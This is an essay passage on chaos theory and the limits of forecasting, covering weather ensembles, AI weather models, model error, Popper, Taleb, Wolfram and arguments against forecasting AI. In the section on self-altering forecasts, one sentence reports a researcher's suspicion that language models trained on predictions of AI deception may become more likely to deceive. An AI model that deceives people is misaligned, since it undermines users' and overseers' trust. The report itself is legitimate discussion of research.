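In the table, A is "the number started between 0.200000 and 0.200001" and B is "the number is above 0.9". At step 12, knowing A raises the probability of B from 20.5% to 100%. At step 30, it makes practically no difference. In a chaotic system, information that is old enough becomes irrelevant to the probability of any event, to any chosen degree of precision. Werndl proposes that this is the kind of unpredictability that chaos adds. It does not happen with a planet on a regular orbit, whose position a century ago is still very useful for predicting where it is tonight.

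Werndl rejects several rival answers. One is that in a chaotic system no starting error, however small, guarantees an accurate forecast for all future time. This also holds for a number that grows by 10% at every step, which is not chaotic. Another comes from the philosopher Peter Smith, who saw the novelty in a combination of order and disorder: trajectories predictably settle onto an attractor but move unpredictably on it. However, many chaotic systems have no attractor in this sense, and some non-chaotic systems show the same combination. The logistic map with the multiplier 4, for example, is chaotic but has no such attractor because its values move over the entire range.

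Over a short period, errors in a chaotic system can shrink as well as grow. Werndl rejects the most common view, that they grow rapidly or exponentially over any finite period, and traces it partly to a misreading of the Lyapunov exponent, which is an average over infinite time. In the logistic map, for example, one step multiplies a small error by the size of 4 − 8x, where x is the map's current value. This factor is nearly four when x is close to 0 or 1 and nearly zero when x is close to a half. The error shrinks whenever x is between 0.375 and 0.625, which is 16% of the time. Errors double at each step only on average. Lorenz's equations of 1963 also have regions in which errors shrink for a while.

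Not everyone would define chaos as mixing. Some definitions require errors to grow exponentially on average, which Werndl's does not. For some physical systems, mixing is a conjecture based on computer simulations. But the result about old information holds for any system that is mixing, whether or not it counts as chaotic.

According to Werndl, events in a chaotic system that are far enough apart in time are practically as independent as coin tosses, but the theorem does not establish how far apart they must be. Knowing that a system is chaotic is therefore not enough to determine how long a forecast will remain useful.

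### Ensemble forecasts of the weather

Weather forecasters apply the approach shown in the table for the logistic map to the atmosphere. An ensemble forecast consists of many runs of a weather model from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the observations. Suppose that in some town it rains on 30% of April days. Of 50 runs, 49 might show rain tomorrow, which gives a probability of 98%. For the same day next week, it might be 33 runs, or 66%. For a day next month, it will be about 15 runs, or 30%, which is just the town's usual rate for April. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) summarizes earlier research that puts the limit at which ensembles still have some skill at about 23 days, well beyond the usual two weeks for a single forecast.

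Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, recalls that forecasters took some persuading as ensemble forecasting developed at the British Met Office and then at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In November 1985 the Met Office began issuing monthly forecasts from seven runs started 12 hours apart, grouping the resulting weather patterns to get probabilities. Palmer believes this was the first real-time ensemble system of its kind. Few people objected to probabilities a month ahead, since nobody expected a single run to be right for so long. But when Palmer and colleagues proposed an ensemble for the next ten days, opponents argued that this was well within the two-week limit on prediction, and that the computing power should go into making the single best forecast as good as possible.

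Palmer argues that the two-week limit on weather forecasts is only an average. On some days the atmosphere is so unstable that small errors grow quickly and a forecast can fail within hours. In October 1987 forecasters missed a storm that brought hurricane-force gusts to southern England, and the next morning a BBC presenter asked on air why they couldn't see it coming three hours ahead. In Palmer's view, a finer model would not solve the problem in general and might even make it worse by representing the instability more faithfully.

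A different proposal at the time was to keep the single forecast and attach an estimate of its reliability. The Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes said that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill". Palmer agreed that this would be valuable but thought it would not go far enough. If the forecast for that October night had been "fairly calm, but with a large likely error", nobody in southern England would have known to expect a hurricane-force wind. An ensemble in which some runs contained a violent storm would have shown the risk. Averaging the runs into one forecast is a bad idea for the same reason. The average usually has a smaller error, but it smooths away the extreme events that people most need to hear about.

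The ensemble in the table is well calibrated, but a real one may not be. The forecaster has to choose starting states that differ by as much as the observations are likely to be wrong, and the model itself has errors. When researchers at the European Centre first added random noise to the starting state, their model smoothed it away and the runs stayed too close together, which makes the probabilities overconfident. The centre dealt with this by choosing disturbances that the atmosphere would amplify, and later by adding random variation to the model's physics, but Palmer says that ensembles with too little spread have been a nuisance ever since. Forecasters can detect this fault because they issue forecasts every day and can compare their probabilities with what happens.

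### Weather and climate

Lorenz (1975) distinguished two kinds of prediction. Predictions of the first kind concern the order in which states of the atmosphere occur. They start from the present state, and chaos limits them. Predictions of the second kind are not directly concerned with that order. Lorenz's example was the effect on the climate of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. The distinction answers a common objection to climate science, that nobody can predict the temperature in fifty years if nobody can predict the weather in three weeks.

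Suppose somebody lowers the multiplier in the logistic map from 4 to 3.6. The largest value that 3.6x(1 − x) can take is 0.9, so after one step the number can never be above 0.9 again. Individual values are still erratic, and a forecaster can predict the hundredth one no better than before. But the share of time above 0.9 has fallen from 20.5% to zero, and the forecaster can be certain of this without knowing the current number. A weather forecast tries to follow the trajectory for as long as possible, while a climate projection estimates how the distribution changes when something outside the system changes, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air or the heat arriving from the sun. Small disturbances only reorder the weather, as Lorenz said in 1972, but these outside changes can make some kinds of weather more frequent and others rarer.

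Predictions of the second kind are conditional. Lorenz pointed out that an answer to the question about carbon dioxide is a forecast only if somebody also predicts that the concentration will double. Whether it doubles depends on what people burn, which nobody can learn by studying the atmosphere. The distinction between the two kinds of prediction shows that the failure of weather forecasts after two weeks is not evidence against climate projections, but it does not prove that any particular projection is right, since a model with the wrong physics may give the wrong distribution.

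Some forecasts fall between the first and second kinds. Sea surface temperatures change slowly compared with the atmosphere, so a forecast for the coming season can treat them almost as an outside condition. In the 1980s Palmer's group at the Met Office studied how the atmosphere responds to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, with such forecasts in mind. In a model that includes the ocean, the same warm water would be part of the starting state. Whether a prediction is of the first or second kind therefore depends partly on what the forecaster includes in the system.

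For both weather and climate, it makes sense to forecast a distribution of possible outcomes. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, argues that the basic quantity in the prediction equations should be a probability density, because the observations, the models and the outside influences are all uncertain.

### AI models that forecast well without the butterfly effect

AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather, and they now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. Yet they do not reproduce the growth of tiny errors. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig extended their earlier test of Pangu to six AI models, again using starting errors a thousandth of the usual size. In a detailed physics-based model, the energy of the differences between runs grew about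 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Some of the AI models showed no fast growth. Others did, but only because of numerical noise, and in two of them it disappeared when the researchers ran the model on a different type of processor. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues looked at four models designed to produce ensembles. Errors in these models did spread from small scales to large ones, but the models reproduced the rapid initial growth poorly.

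In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attributed both the skill of AI weather models and their missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained networks of identical design on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but missed the butterfly effect. Networks trained on everything showed something very like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu behaves similarly. Its version with a 24-hour time step gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while errors grow much faster in the one-hour version, which is useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers' explanation is that the coarser models learn the average effect of small processes on large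 ones without following each small process, and so avoid the errors that following them would bring. The models are still chaotic in the ordinary sense, since a small change in the starting state grows exponentially.

These results show that a model can forecast large-scale weather well for days without representing the butterfly effect. Everyday forecasts start with errors so large that the growth of tiny ones hardly matters, and Selz and Craig see no sign so far that omitting the effect harms these forecasts. There may still be a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be forecast. Some of the AI models imply that forecasts could reach any distance ahead if the starting error were small enough, but the physics-based model, which Selz and Craig consider more reliable on this question, gave a limit of 12 to 13 days by their measure.

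Vonich and Hakim disagree, concluding that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for at least 30 days. They adjusted the starting states of the AI model GraphCast until its forecasts matched the actual weather as closely as possible. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted for more than 30 days. But the method requires data on the later weather, and nobody has found a way to identify such starting states in real time. The adjusted states also helped another AI model, Pangu, far less, where the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. So at least part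 of the original gain probably came from starting states that compensated for flaws in the model, which makes that gain weaker evidence about the atmosphere.

A model that forecasts well over a few days may still get the long-run distribution wrong. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading AI models for a simulated year. Such models forecast very well up to about 15 days, but in longer runs they often became unstable. Some produced values that grew without limit, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some stopped following the seasons.

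## Reasons why even the odds may be unknown

A forecaster who falls back on the base rate needs the right one. With the multiplier at 4, the logistic map gives a number between 0.2 and 0.4 on about 14% of steps. If the multiplier is really 3.83, the number settles, from almost any start, into a cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. None of these lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the long-run chance of finding the number there is zero.

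The butterfly effect cannot explain this failure, because small errors die out when the multiplier is 3.83. Once the number is close to the cycle, an error in it shrinks by about two thirds every three steps, and anyone who knew the rule could predict which of the three values would come up a thousand steps later. Someone who believed the multiplier was 4 would have the wrong odds however precisely they measured the starting number.

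A structural model error is an error in a model's equations or parameters rather than its starting state. It is one of six reasons to doubt a forecaster's odds that don't depend on the butterfly effect, and philosophers of science have debated it at length.

### The demon and his apprentices

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the exact present state of the world, and can calculate everything that follows. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) gives this demon two apprentices with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true laws but has slightly imprecise measurements. The Freshman has equally imprecise measurements and a model that is slightly wrong.

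Their task is to forecast the fish population of a pond, as a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman's model is the logistic map, with one step per week. The true rule looks more complicated when written out in full, but it amounts to a small correction. If the Freshman's answer for next week is y, the true value is

y − 0.02y(1 − y)

which is never more than 0.005 lower. Here is what happens if both rules start from exactly the same number:

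| Week | Freshman's model | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

Instead of relying on a single run, each apprentice makes an ensemble forecast from 1,024 starting values, which gives a probability for each of 32 equal parts of the range. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities overlap fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, and the Freshman gives a very low probability to what actually happens. The Senior's probabilities remain as good as the measurements allow. When Frigg and colleagues repeated this from 2,048 different starts, the Freshman's eight-week probabilities agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases and were seriously misleading in almost half.

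An earlier version of the story, in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2013), had the pond's owner bet on whether the pond would be more or less than half full in eight weeks. From one starting point, the model made one answer practically certain when the other actually had a 90% chance.

Next, the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, when his probabilities still look good. He pays out at the odds his model implies, so a £1 bet on a 1% outcome returns £100 if it wins. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each and no special knowledge. Each bets a tenth of his money every round, the first on outcomes to which the model gives more than 50%, the second on those between 25% and 50%, and so on down to the longest shots. After 2,500 rounds, seven have multiplied their money at least tenfold and two are broke. A further test used 2,048 starting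 points and gave each casino £1 million. Most went bust within a few rounds, and the last went bust after 40. The heavy losses come from long shots. If an outcome to which the model gives 1% happens 5% of the time, each £1 bet on it returns £5 on average.

The Freshman can protect himself by never treating an outcome as less likely than some minimum. With a minimum of 5%, two gamblers still make money. With 10%, one does, and with 20%, none do. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities, since he might quote 95% for an outcome and 20% for its opposite.

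Frigg and colleagues conclude that model error is a worse problem than the butterfly effect. Forecasters can use an ensemble to deal with an uncertain starting state, but they have no comparable remedy for a wrong model. Frigg and colleagues reject averaging over all possible models as a remedy, because nobody can list them all or say how much weight each deserves. Erica Thompson named the problem the hawkmoth effect, after an insect better camouflaged than a butterfly. In their 2014 poster *The hawkmoth effect*, Thompson and Smith called the butterfly effect "a solved problem" for scientists working on climate prediction.

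Chaos still plays a part in the pond, because the Freshman's model introduces a new error of up to 0.005 every week, and the map amplifies it as it would an error in the starting state. The same stretching spreads out both sets of probabilities, so that by weeks 16 and 32 they look alike again and resemble the long-run distribution of the logistic map. The Freshman's odds are therefore misleading in the middle weeks, but his base rates are about right. Frigg and colleagues warn against expecting this in general, and with a multiplier of 3.83 the base rates are wrong too.

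### How far the example reaches

Frigg and colleagues cannot generalize from a single pond to most models, so they turn to the mathematics of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale showed that some systems cannot be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues infer that forecasters should assume a nonlinear model is structurally unstable until somebody shows otherwise. They call this a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof. They mainly criticize detailed local climate projections, such as a British project's estimate of a 50% probability that London's summer rainfall would fall by 20–30% by the 2080s. They stress that their argument does not cast doubt on human-caused climate change.

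In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016), Winsberg and Goodwin replied to the claim that model error sends accurate probability forecasts to "the sweet land of idle dreams". Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg gave the fullest version of the reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). In a chaotic system, almost every small error in the starting state grows large. A system is structurally unstable if, however close to it one looks, at least one similar system behaves differently in kind, even if the errors never become large. A forecaster could therefore know that a model is structurally unstable and slightly wrong, and still get excellent forecasts from it for as long as they are needed. Nabergall and colleagues point out that astronomers can predict the solar system even though it is structurally unstable.

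They also deny that the pond illustrates structural instability. The standard definition for step-by-step rules covers only rules that can be run backwards, and the logistic map cannot be, because 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. Their more telling objection is to how Frigg and colleagues measure the closeness of two models, which is by the largest error in a single step. By that standard, adding a small amount of any other rule to the logistic map produces a model close to it. Some of these models will diverge from the logistic map quickly, and others never will. Nobody has shown that the errors scientists make in practice resemble the one in the pond example.

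One of Nabergall and colleagues' supporting points is weaker. The 2013 version of the story prints a slightly different true rule, whose largest one-step error is 0.04, not the 0.005 given in the text. This is more likely a misprint than a sign of how artificial the measure is, as they take it to be, because the two formulas differ only in the signs of two terms.

Nabergall and colleagues agree that model error sometimes matters more than the butterfly effect. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European ensemble accurately forecast its landfall in New York, while the American ensemble predicted it would head out to sea. They attribute the disagreement to small differences between the models, not to uncertainty about the starting state. They think most small changes to a climate model make little difference, and that only evidence about the particular model can show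 which ones matter.

The two sides still disagree. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that the criticisms fail. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides accept that model error can be a serious problem and disagree mainly about how widespread the problem is. Lam thinks it is hopeless to demand proof that a climate model is structurally stable, and would instead ask whether the particular prediction still holds after small changes to the model.

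Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, thinks the comparison with chaos is misleading, because the speed at which errors grow means little until one knows how precise a forecast has to be and for when. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences in it take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Dethier is more concerned with whether assumptions that the evidence cannot tell apart lead to different conclusions. Astronomers of the 17th century could barely distinguish an elliptical orbit with the sun at one focus from one with the sun at the centre. The first implies that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and the second that it grows in proportion to the distance. Anyone who derived the law of gravity from the shape of the orbit alone would therefore have been taking a big risk, even though no error grows over time in this case.

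The critics seem right that the pond example does not shift the burden of proof onto every forecaster. It shows that a small model error can make the calculated odds badly wrong, but nobody has shown that small errors usually do this.

Frigg and colleagues mention weather, climate, electricity demand and stock control but not AI, though Dethier's test carries over to it easily. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every six months. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year the first curve has grown 4-fold and the second 4.3-fold, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. After four years the first has grown 256-fold and the second about 40,000-fold, and after five years the second has no finite value. Neither curve is chaotic, and a 10% error in the starting level stays a 10% error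 for as long as the curve has a value. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve of the second kind, and the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized this choice the same year in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

### When conditions change

A base rate from old records, even one that correctly describes the past, goes out of date if the process that produced the records changes. The process is fixed by definition in the logistic map, but Frigg and colleagues note that models of many real systems, including the climate, have no fixed long-run distribution. Statisticians call such systems non-stationary. The cause of the change may be slow, large and visible, like rising carbon dioxide, so this problem does not depend on small differences growing.

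For example, AI solved none of the seven Millennium Prize Problems between 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes, and the end of 2025. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. With no successes in 26 years, this gives 1/28, or 3.6%, for 2026. In that year AI produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations and helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One surprising year does not prove that 3.6% was too low, but the rule gives 2001 and 2025 equal weight in estimating the chance for 2026, and anyone who had followed AI would have given 2025 more.

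Using only recent records is of limited help because there are few of them. If an event has a 10% chance each year, an estimate from 20 years of records will typically be off by nearly seven percentage points. Waiting for more data reduces this error but gives conditions more time to change.

The best reply is that forecasters can forecast the change itself, as climate scientists do, instead of assuming that the future will resemble the past. The experts who gave about 20% on the prize-problem question were evidently not extrapolating from a record of zero. Forecasting the change works best when the forecaster can see what is driving it and has some idea of its effect. Changing conditions can therefore make probabilities and aggregates unreliable when they are based on old frequencies and cover a period long enough for conditions to shift. In AI that period may be a year or two, while the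 base rate for rain in April stays useful for much longer.

### Popper on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, even in principle. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how that knowledge will grow.

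The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If knowledge grows, Popper wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Alasdair MacIntyre gave the standard illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. To explain the prediction, the forecaster has to say what a wheel is, and in doing so has already invented it. This point of logic would hold even in a world where small errors never grew, and Popper made it six years before Lorenz published his three equations.

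Popper was arguing against the belief, which he found in Marx and others, that history follows laws that allow large-scale prophecy. He said his argument does not rule out every social prediction. An economist, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

Popper's argument rules out forecasts that spell out a future idea, and it casts doubt on any forecast that depends on what the idea turns out to be. But one can forecast that a discovery will be made without knowing what is in it. Mayland could give 40% on the prize-problem question without being able to write a single line of a proof. Forecasts of how many patents a country will grant or how much computing power a company will buy need even less insight. A forecaster can put odds on a cure for some disease, but not on an invention that nobody has conceived of yet, so any list of possible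 futures is likely to be incomplete. These gaps matter little over a few months but a great deal over 50 years.

Popper claimed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results. In the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, argued that AGI requires a philosophical breakthrough about how minds create explanations. If so, Popper's argument would apply fully to AGI, because nobody can predict when such an idea will arrive. It applies much less if AGI can come from more computing power, more data and a long series of ordinary improvements, because people can measure and extrapolate these. Popper's argument cannot establish which view is right.

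### Taleb on rare, extreme events

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argues that forecasters usually miss the events that matter most. In *The Black Swan* (2007) he describes a turkey that a farmer feeds daily for a thousand days. Each meal gives the turkey more evidence that the farmer is kind, so its confidence is highest just before it is killed for Thanksgiving, an event that appears nowhere in its otherwise excellent data.

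Taleb's argument has two premises. The first is that in some domains a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand people hardly changes their average height, but adding the richest person alive multiplies their average wealth many times over. The second is that past records contain too few extreme cases to show how likely or how large the next one will be.

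A little mathematics shows why this is so awkward. Suppose that the chance of a loss larger than x, in some unit, is

x^(−a)

for every x above 1. A forecaster may be unable to tell from the data whether a is 1.5 or 2. For a loss above 2 units, the two values give chances of 35% and 25%, which is a tolerable disagreement. For a loss above 1,000 units, they give about 32 in a million and 1 in a million. The average loss is a/(a − 1), which is 2 units when a is 2, 3 units when a is 1.5, and 11 units when a is 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and no amount of data will make the sample average settle down.

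The logistic map has none of these problems. Its values stay between 0 and 1, so no single step can dominate the average, and one can estimate the odds from a long record. Extreme events would make the odds just as hard to estimate even if each event were independent of everything before it, though Taleb also discusses Poincaré and Lorenz in the book as a further reason for modesty.

Chaos makes point forecasts unreliable but often leaves totals and averages predictable. On this argument, totals and averages are the least reliable forecasts where extremes dominate, and a long horizon makes them worse because it leaves more time for an extreme event. Forecasts with a yes-or-no answer are much more reliable, as Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, noted in a 2013 paper. A person who gives a market crash a 5% chance can lose at most one point on the Brier score, however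 deep the crash, but an investor's loss has no such limit. They concluded that success on yes-or-no questions is real but may be weak evidence of how well someone is protected against disaster.

The argument can also be applied too widely. Many quantities are not like wealth, and even for those that are, a forecaster can report a range of plausible values for *a* instead of a single value. Taleb's examples in *The Black Swan* include the computer, the internet and the laser, whose importance almost nobody foresaw, but not the future of AI. For AI, his argument would matter most for estimates of the total damage or the total economic gain, and least for questions such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date.

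### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people may reach them and change what they do, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it will, and called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when people stay at home because of a warning about an epidemic. Forecasts often push people in a direction that is easy to guess, unlike the tiny disturbance made by a butterfly, whose results cannot be traced.

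Sometimes a forecaster can allow in advance for people's reactions to the forecast. Suppose that a candidate would get 54% of the vote without a published forecast, and that she loses half a point to the underdog for every point by which a forecast puts her above 50%. A forecast of 54% would then be wrong, because she would get 52%, but a forecast of 52.7% would be right. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one such self-confirming forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

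When people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no probability that stays correct once it is published. For example, a bank might have a 60% chance of failing, and a regulator might be ready to rescue it if the published chance is 30% or more, which would cut the true chance to 10%. Publishing any figure of 30% or more would then make the true chance 10%, while publishing a lower figure would leave it at 60%, so every figure the forecaster could publish would be wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by keeping the forecast private or by making it conditional, with a 60% chance if the regulator does nothing and 10% if it steps in.

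The problem affects all three kinds of forecast, but only when they are public, influential and early enough for somebody to react. An obscure entry in a forecasting tournament, for example, is unaffected. AI has some plausible examples. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and the chip industry came to use his forecast as a timetable. Language models learn from text that includes predictions that AI will deceive people, and the AI researcher Alex Turner suspects that this may make them more likely to do it (*Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*, 2025).

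### Wolfram on computations without shortcuts

Even with a perfect model and a perfectly known starting state, a forecaster may have no substantially quicker way to find out what a process will do than to run it. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, calls such a process computationally irreducible. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he studied rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to simple rules. Under one of them, Rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour was black, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, but not if both of these conditions hold. From a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose central column looks random. Wolfram knew of no way to find the colour of a distant cell in that column that was substantially quicker than running the rule up to that step.

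A system can be chaotic and still have a shortcut to its later states, as the logistic map with its parameter set to 4 shows. Each step of the map doubles an angle, so anyone who knows the starting angle exactly can find the thousandth value in one calculation, by multiplying the angle by 2^1000 and folding the result back into range. With Rule 30, the starting state is known exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow, yet the forecaster still has to compute every step.

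Wolfram's further premise is that irreducible processes are common in nature and society. This is a hypothesis based on many computer experiments, and nobody has proved it for most real systems. Even where a process is irreducible, that mainly limits prediction of its exact trajectory. The central column of Rule 30 is black about half the time in every long stretch computed so far, so a forecaster can give a distant cell a 50% chance of being black without running the rule. Wolfram says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of reducibility", features that do have shortcuts, and he regards science as largely the search for them. Some general questions remain out of reach, however. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

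Of the thinkers discussed here, Wolfram applies his argument to AI most directly. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he argues that people cannot both let AI systems make full use of their computing power and know in advance everything the systems will do. This claim concerns the exact behaviour of a particular system. A developer can still estimate how often the system makes a certain mistake by running it ten thousand times, provided the tests resemble real use. The claim has even less bearing on forecasts of AI spending, or of the year some system will pass a given test.

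### Which forecasts are at risk

| Argument | Forecasts most at risk | Range | Applied to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error, in structure or parameters | Probabilities from a model; sometimes base rates | From when model and world diverge; in the pond, a middle stretch | Not by Frigg and colleagues; titotal criticizes a growth curve |
| Changing conditions | Probabilities and aggregates based on old frequencies | Longer than conditions stay the same | Fits AI milestones such as the prize problems |
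| Popper: future knowledge | Point forecasts of what people will discover, and of its effects | Mostly decades | Popper mentions machines; Deutsch's view of AGI invites it |
| Taleb: extreme events | Totals and averages; yes-or-no forecasts much less | Any, and worse over long periods | Not in *The Black Swan*; fits total damage or gain |
| Self-altering forecasts | All three kinds, if public and influential | Long enough for people to react | Yes, by Turner |
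| Wolfram: irreducibility | Exact trajectories | Beyond what anyone can compute in time | Yes, by Wolfram, to the behaviour of AI systems |

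## The argument from chaos against all AI forecasting

Model error, changing conditions and the growth of knowledge can all spoil a forecast without any help from the butterfly effect. The popular argument against forecasting AI uses nothing but the butterfly effect, and it reaches a far more sweeping conclusion:

1. The development of AI depends sensitively on small events.
2. Nobody can predict such a system beyond a short horizon.
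3. The AI futures that people argue about lie beyond that horizon.
4. So no forecast of them has any value.

### Who makes the argument

It is hard to find anyone who defends all four steps in print. The mathematician James Yorke, who wrote the paper that gave chaos its name with his student T. Y. Li, comes closest. In The Latecomer's *Fifty Years of Chaos*, he calls civilization "far too chaotic for accurate prediction" and doubts that anyone can make meaningful predictions more than ten years ahead. He calls AI "almost an exact corollary of weather forecasting", but his reason is that nobody understands how current AI works, which is a different problem from small errors that grow. He also admires superforecasters, recommends Philip Tetlock's book about them to young people, and thinks a coup in a foreign country may be easier to predict than the weather.

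In the spring of 2026, the philosopher Nigel Warburton used the weather in a similar way in *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly*. He points out that even a forecast of rain in a fortnight can fail, and asks how much harder it must be to predict what humanity will be doing in ten years. He does not mention chaos, and his main complaint comes from the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks that technology executives make predictions to bring about the future they describe. In the podcast conversation *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she says that the future is "unwritten" and that nobody knows what lies ahead. Her argument is about power and free choice, and does not depend on small errors growing.

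A third writer, the political scientist Brian Klaas, relies on chaos openly but is not writing about AI. In *The forces of chance*, he calls confidence in a predictable future "the province of charlatans and fools". Yet he also wants social scientists to make more predictions, even though he expects many to be wrong. He cites a count by the Oxford researcher Mark Verhagen, who looked at ten years of articles in leading journals and found predictions in 12 of 2,414 economics articles, 4 of 743 in political science and none in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

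Critics of *AI 2027* tend not to argue from chaos, though the scenario ought to be a natural target for that argument. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), predicts AI systems that are "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes the scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The neurologist Steven Novella, in The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), says that no one knows how likely it is, because people lose the ability to predict an AI as it becomes more capable than they are. When readers of the forum Hacker News discussed titotal's critique, in a thread copied by the site frontpage, they argued about growth rates and possible plateaus. Others point to old predictions that failed. An article by Simone Stolzoff in Time recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey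 Hinton once foresaw the end of radiology as a job, but ten years later the Mayo Clinic employs 55% more radiologists.

When writing about AI does mention chaos by name, it is often about what an AI could predict, not what people can predict about AI. Mind Matters' *Does the Butterfly Effect Sharply Limit AI's Power?* (2019) is an example. It credits Lorenz with discovering that weather, economies and traffic are "inherently unpredictable", but his equations described air and heated fluid, and he showed nothing about economies or traffic. The four-step argument is therefore best treated as a line of thought people commonly slip into, not as anybody's considered position.

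### Does AI development depend on small events?

Historians argued over a very similar claim about their own subject in the 1990s. In 1991 the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey suggested that history resembles a chaotic equation, in which large results need not have large causes. Her illustration was a herd of deer. Collins (2016), in *Why prediction is pointless*, reproduces Tetlock's summary of it. Next year's herd depends on this year's by the rule

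next year's herd = βx(1 − x)

which is the logistic map with β as its multiplier. More deer have more young, but they also eat up the food and attract wolves. McCloskey compared a β of 3.94 with a β of 3.935. The two herds looked almost identical for years and then, about 25 years in, went completely different ways. How long this takes depends on the size of the herd at the start. If both herds start at 0.2, they stay within 0.04 of each other for 13 years, but by year 17 one is at 0.22 and the other at 0.67.

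This example does not show the butterfly effect, in which one small disturbance changes the state of a system but not the laws it follows. McCloskey kept the same starting herd and changed the rule by which the deer breed and starve, and the new rule applied every year. Changing a rule can change the odds as well as the path, as the multiplier of 3.83 did. At a β of 3.93754, which lies between McCloskey's two values, the herd settles from almost any start into a six-year cycle. To show sensitivity to small events, McCloskey would have had to keep β fixed and add one deer. At either of her values, the herd's path would almost certainly have diverged then too, but she would have learned only about the equation.

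The philosopher George Reisch made a more careful case the same year. He argued that if history is chaotic, nobody can explain a long stretch of it by applying general laws to its starting conditions, because nobody could know those conditions precisely enough. Historians instead have to go through events in short steps, roughly as a narrative does.

Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman replied in 1995 that the analogy fails on closer analysis. Words like "chaotic" and "sensitive dependence" have a precise meaning only within a mathematical theory that specifies which quantities make up the system's state and which equations govern them. Outside the theory, they thought, chaos is at best "an extremely loose heuristic". Reisch answered that their objection would also count against historians who borrow ideas from non-chaotic science. He also considered whether history might be sensitive only at certain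 times and places, which would make it much less like the weather.

Roth and Ryckman's objection applies fully to AI. Nobody has written equations for the AI industry that would let us calculate a Lyapunov exponent, or even agreed on the variables. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked into whether people and societies are chaotic and found the answer less clear than it had hoped. Chaos seemed at least possible on nearly every scale that matters to human behaviour. But the group thought human behaviour was clearly not entirely unpredictable, since people can predict some of it long in advance.

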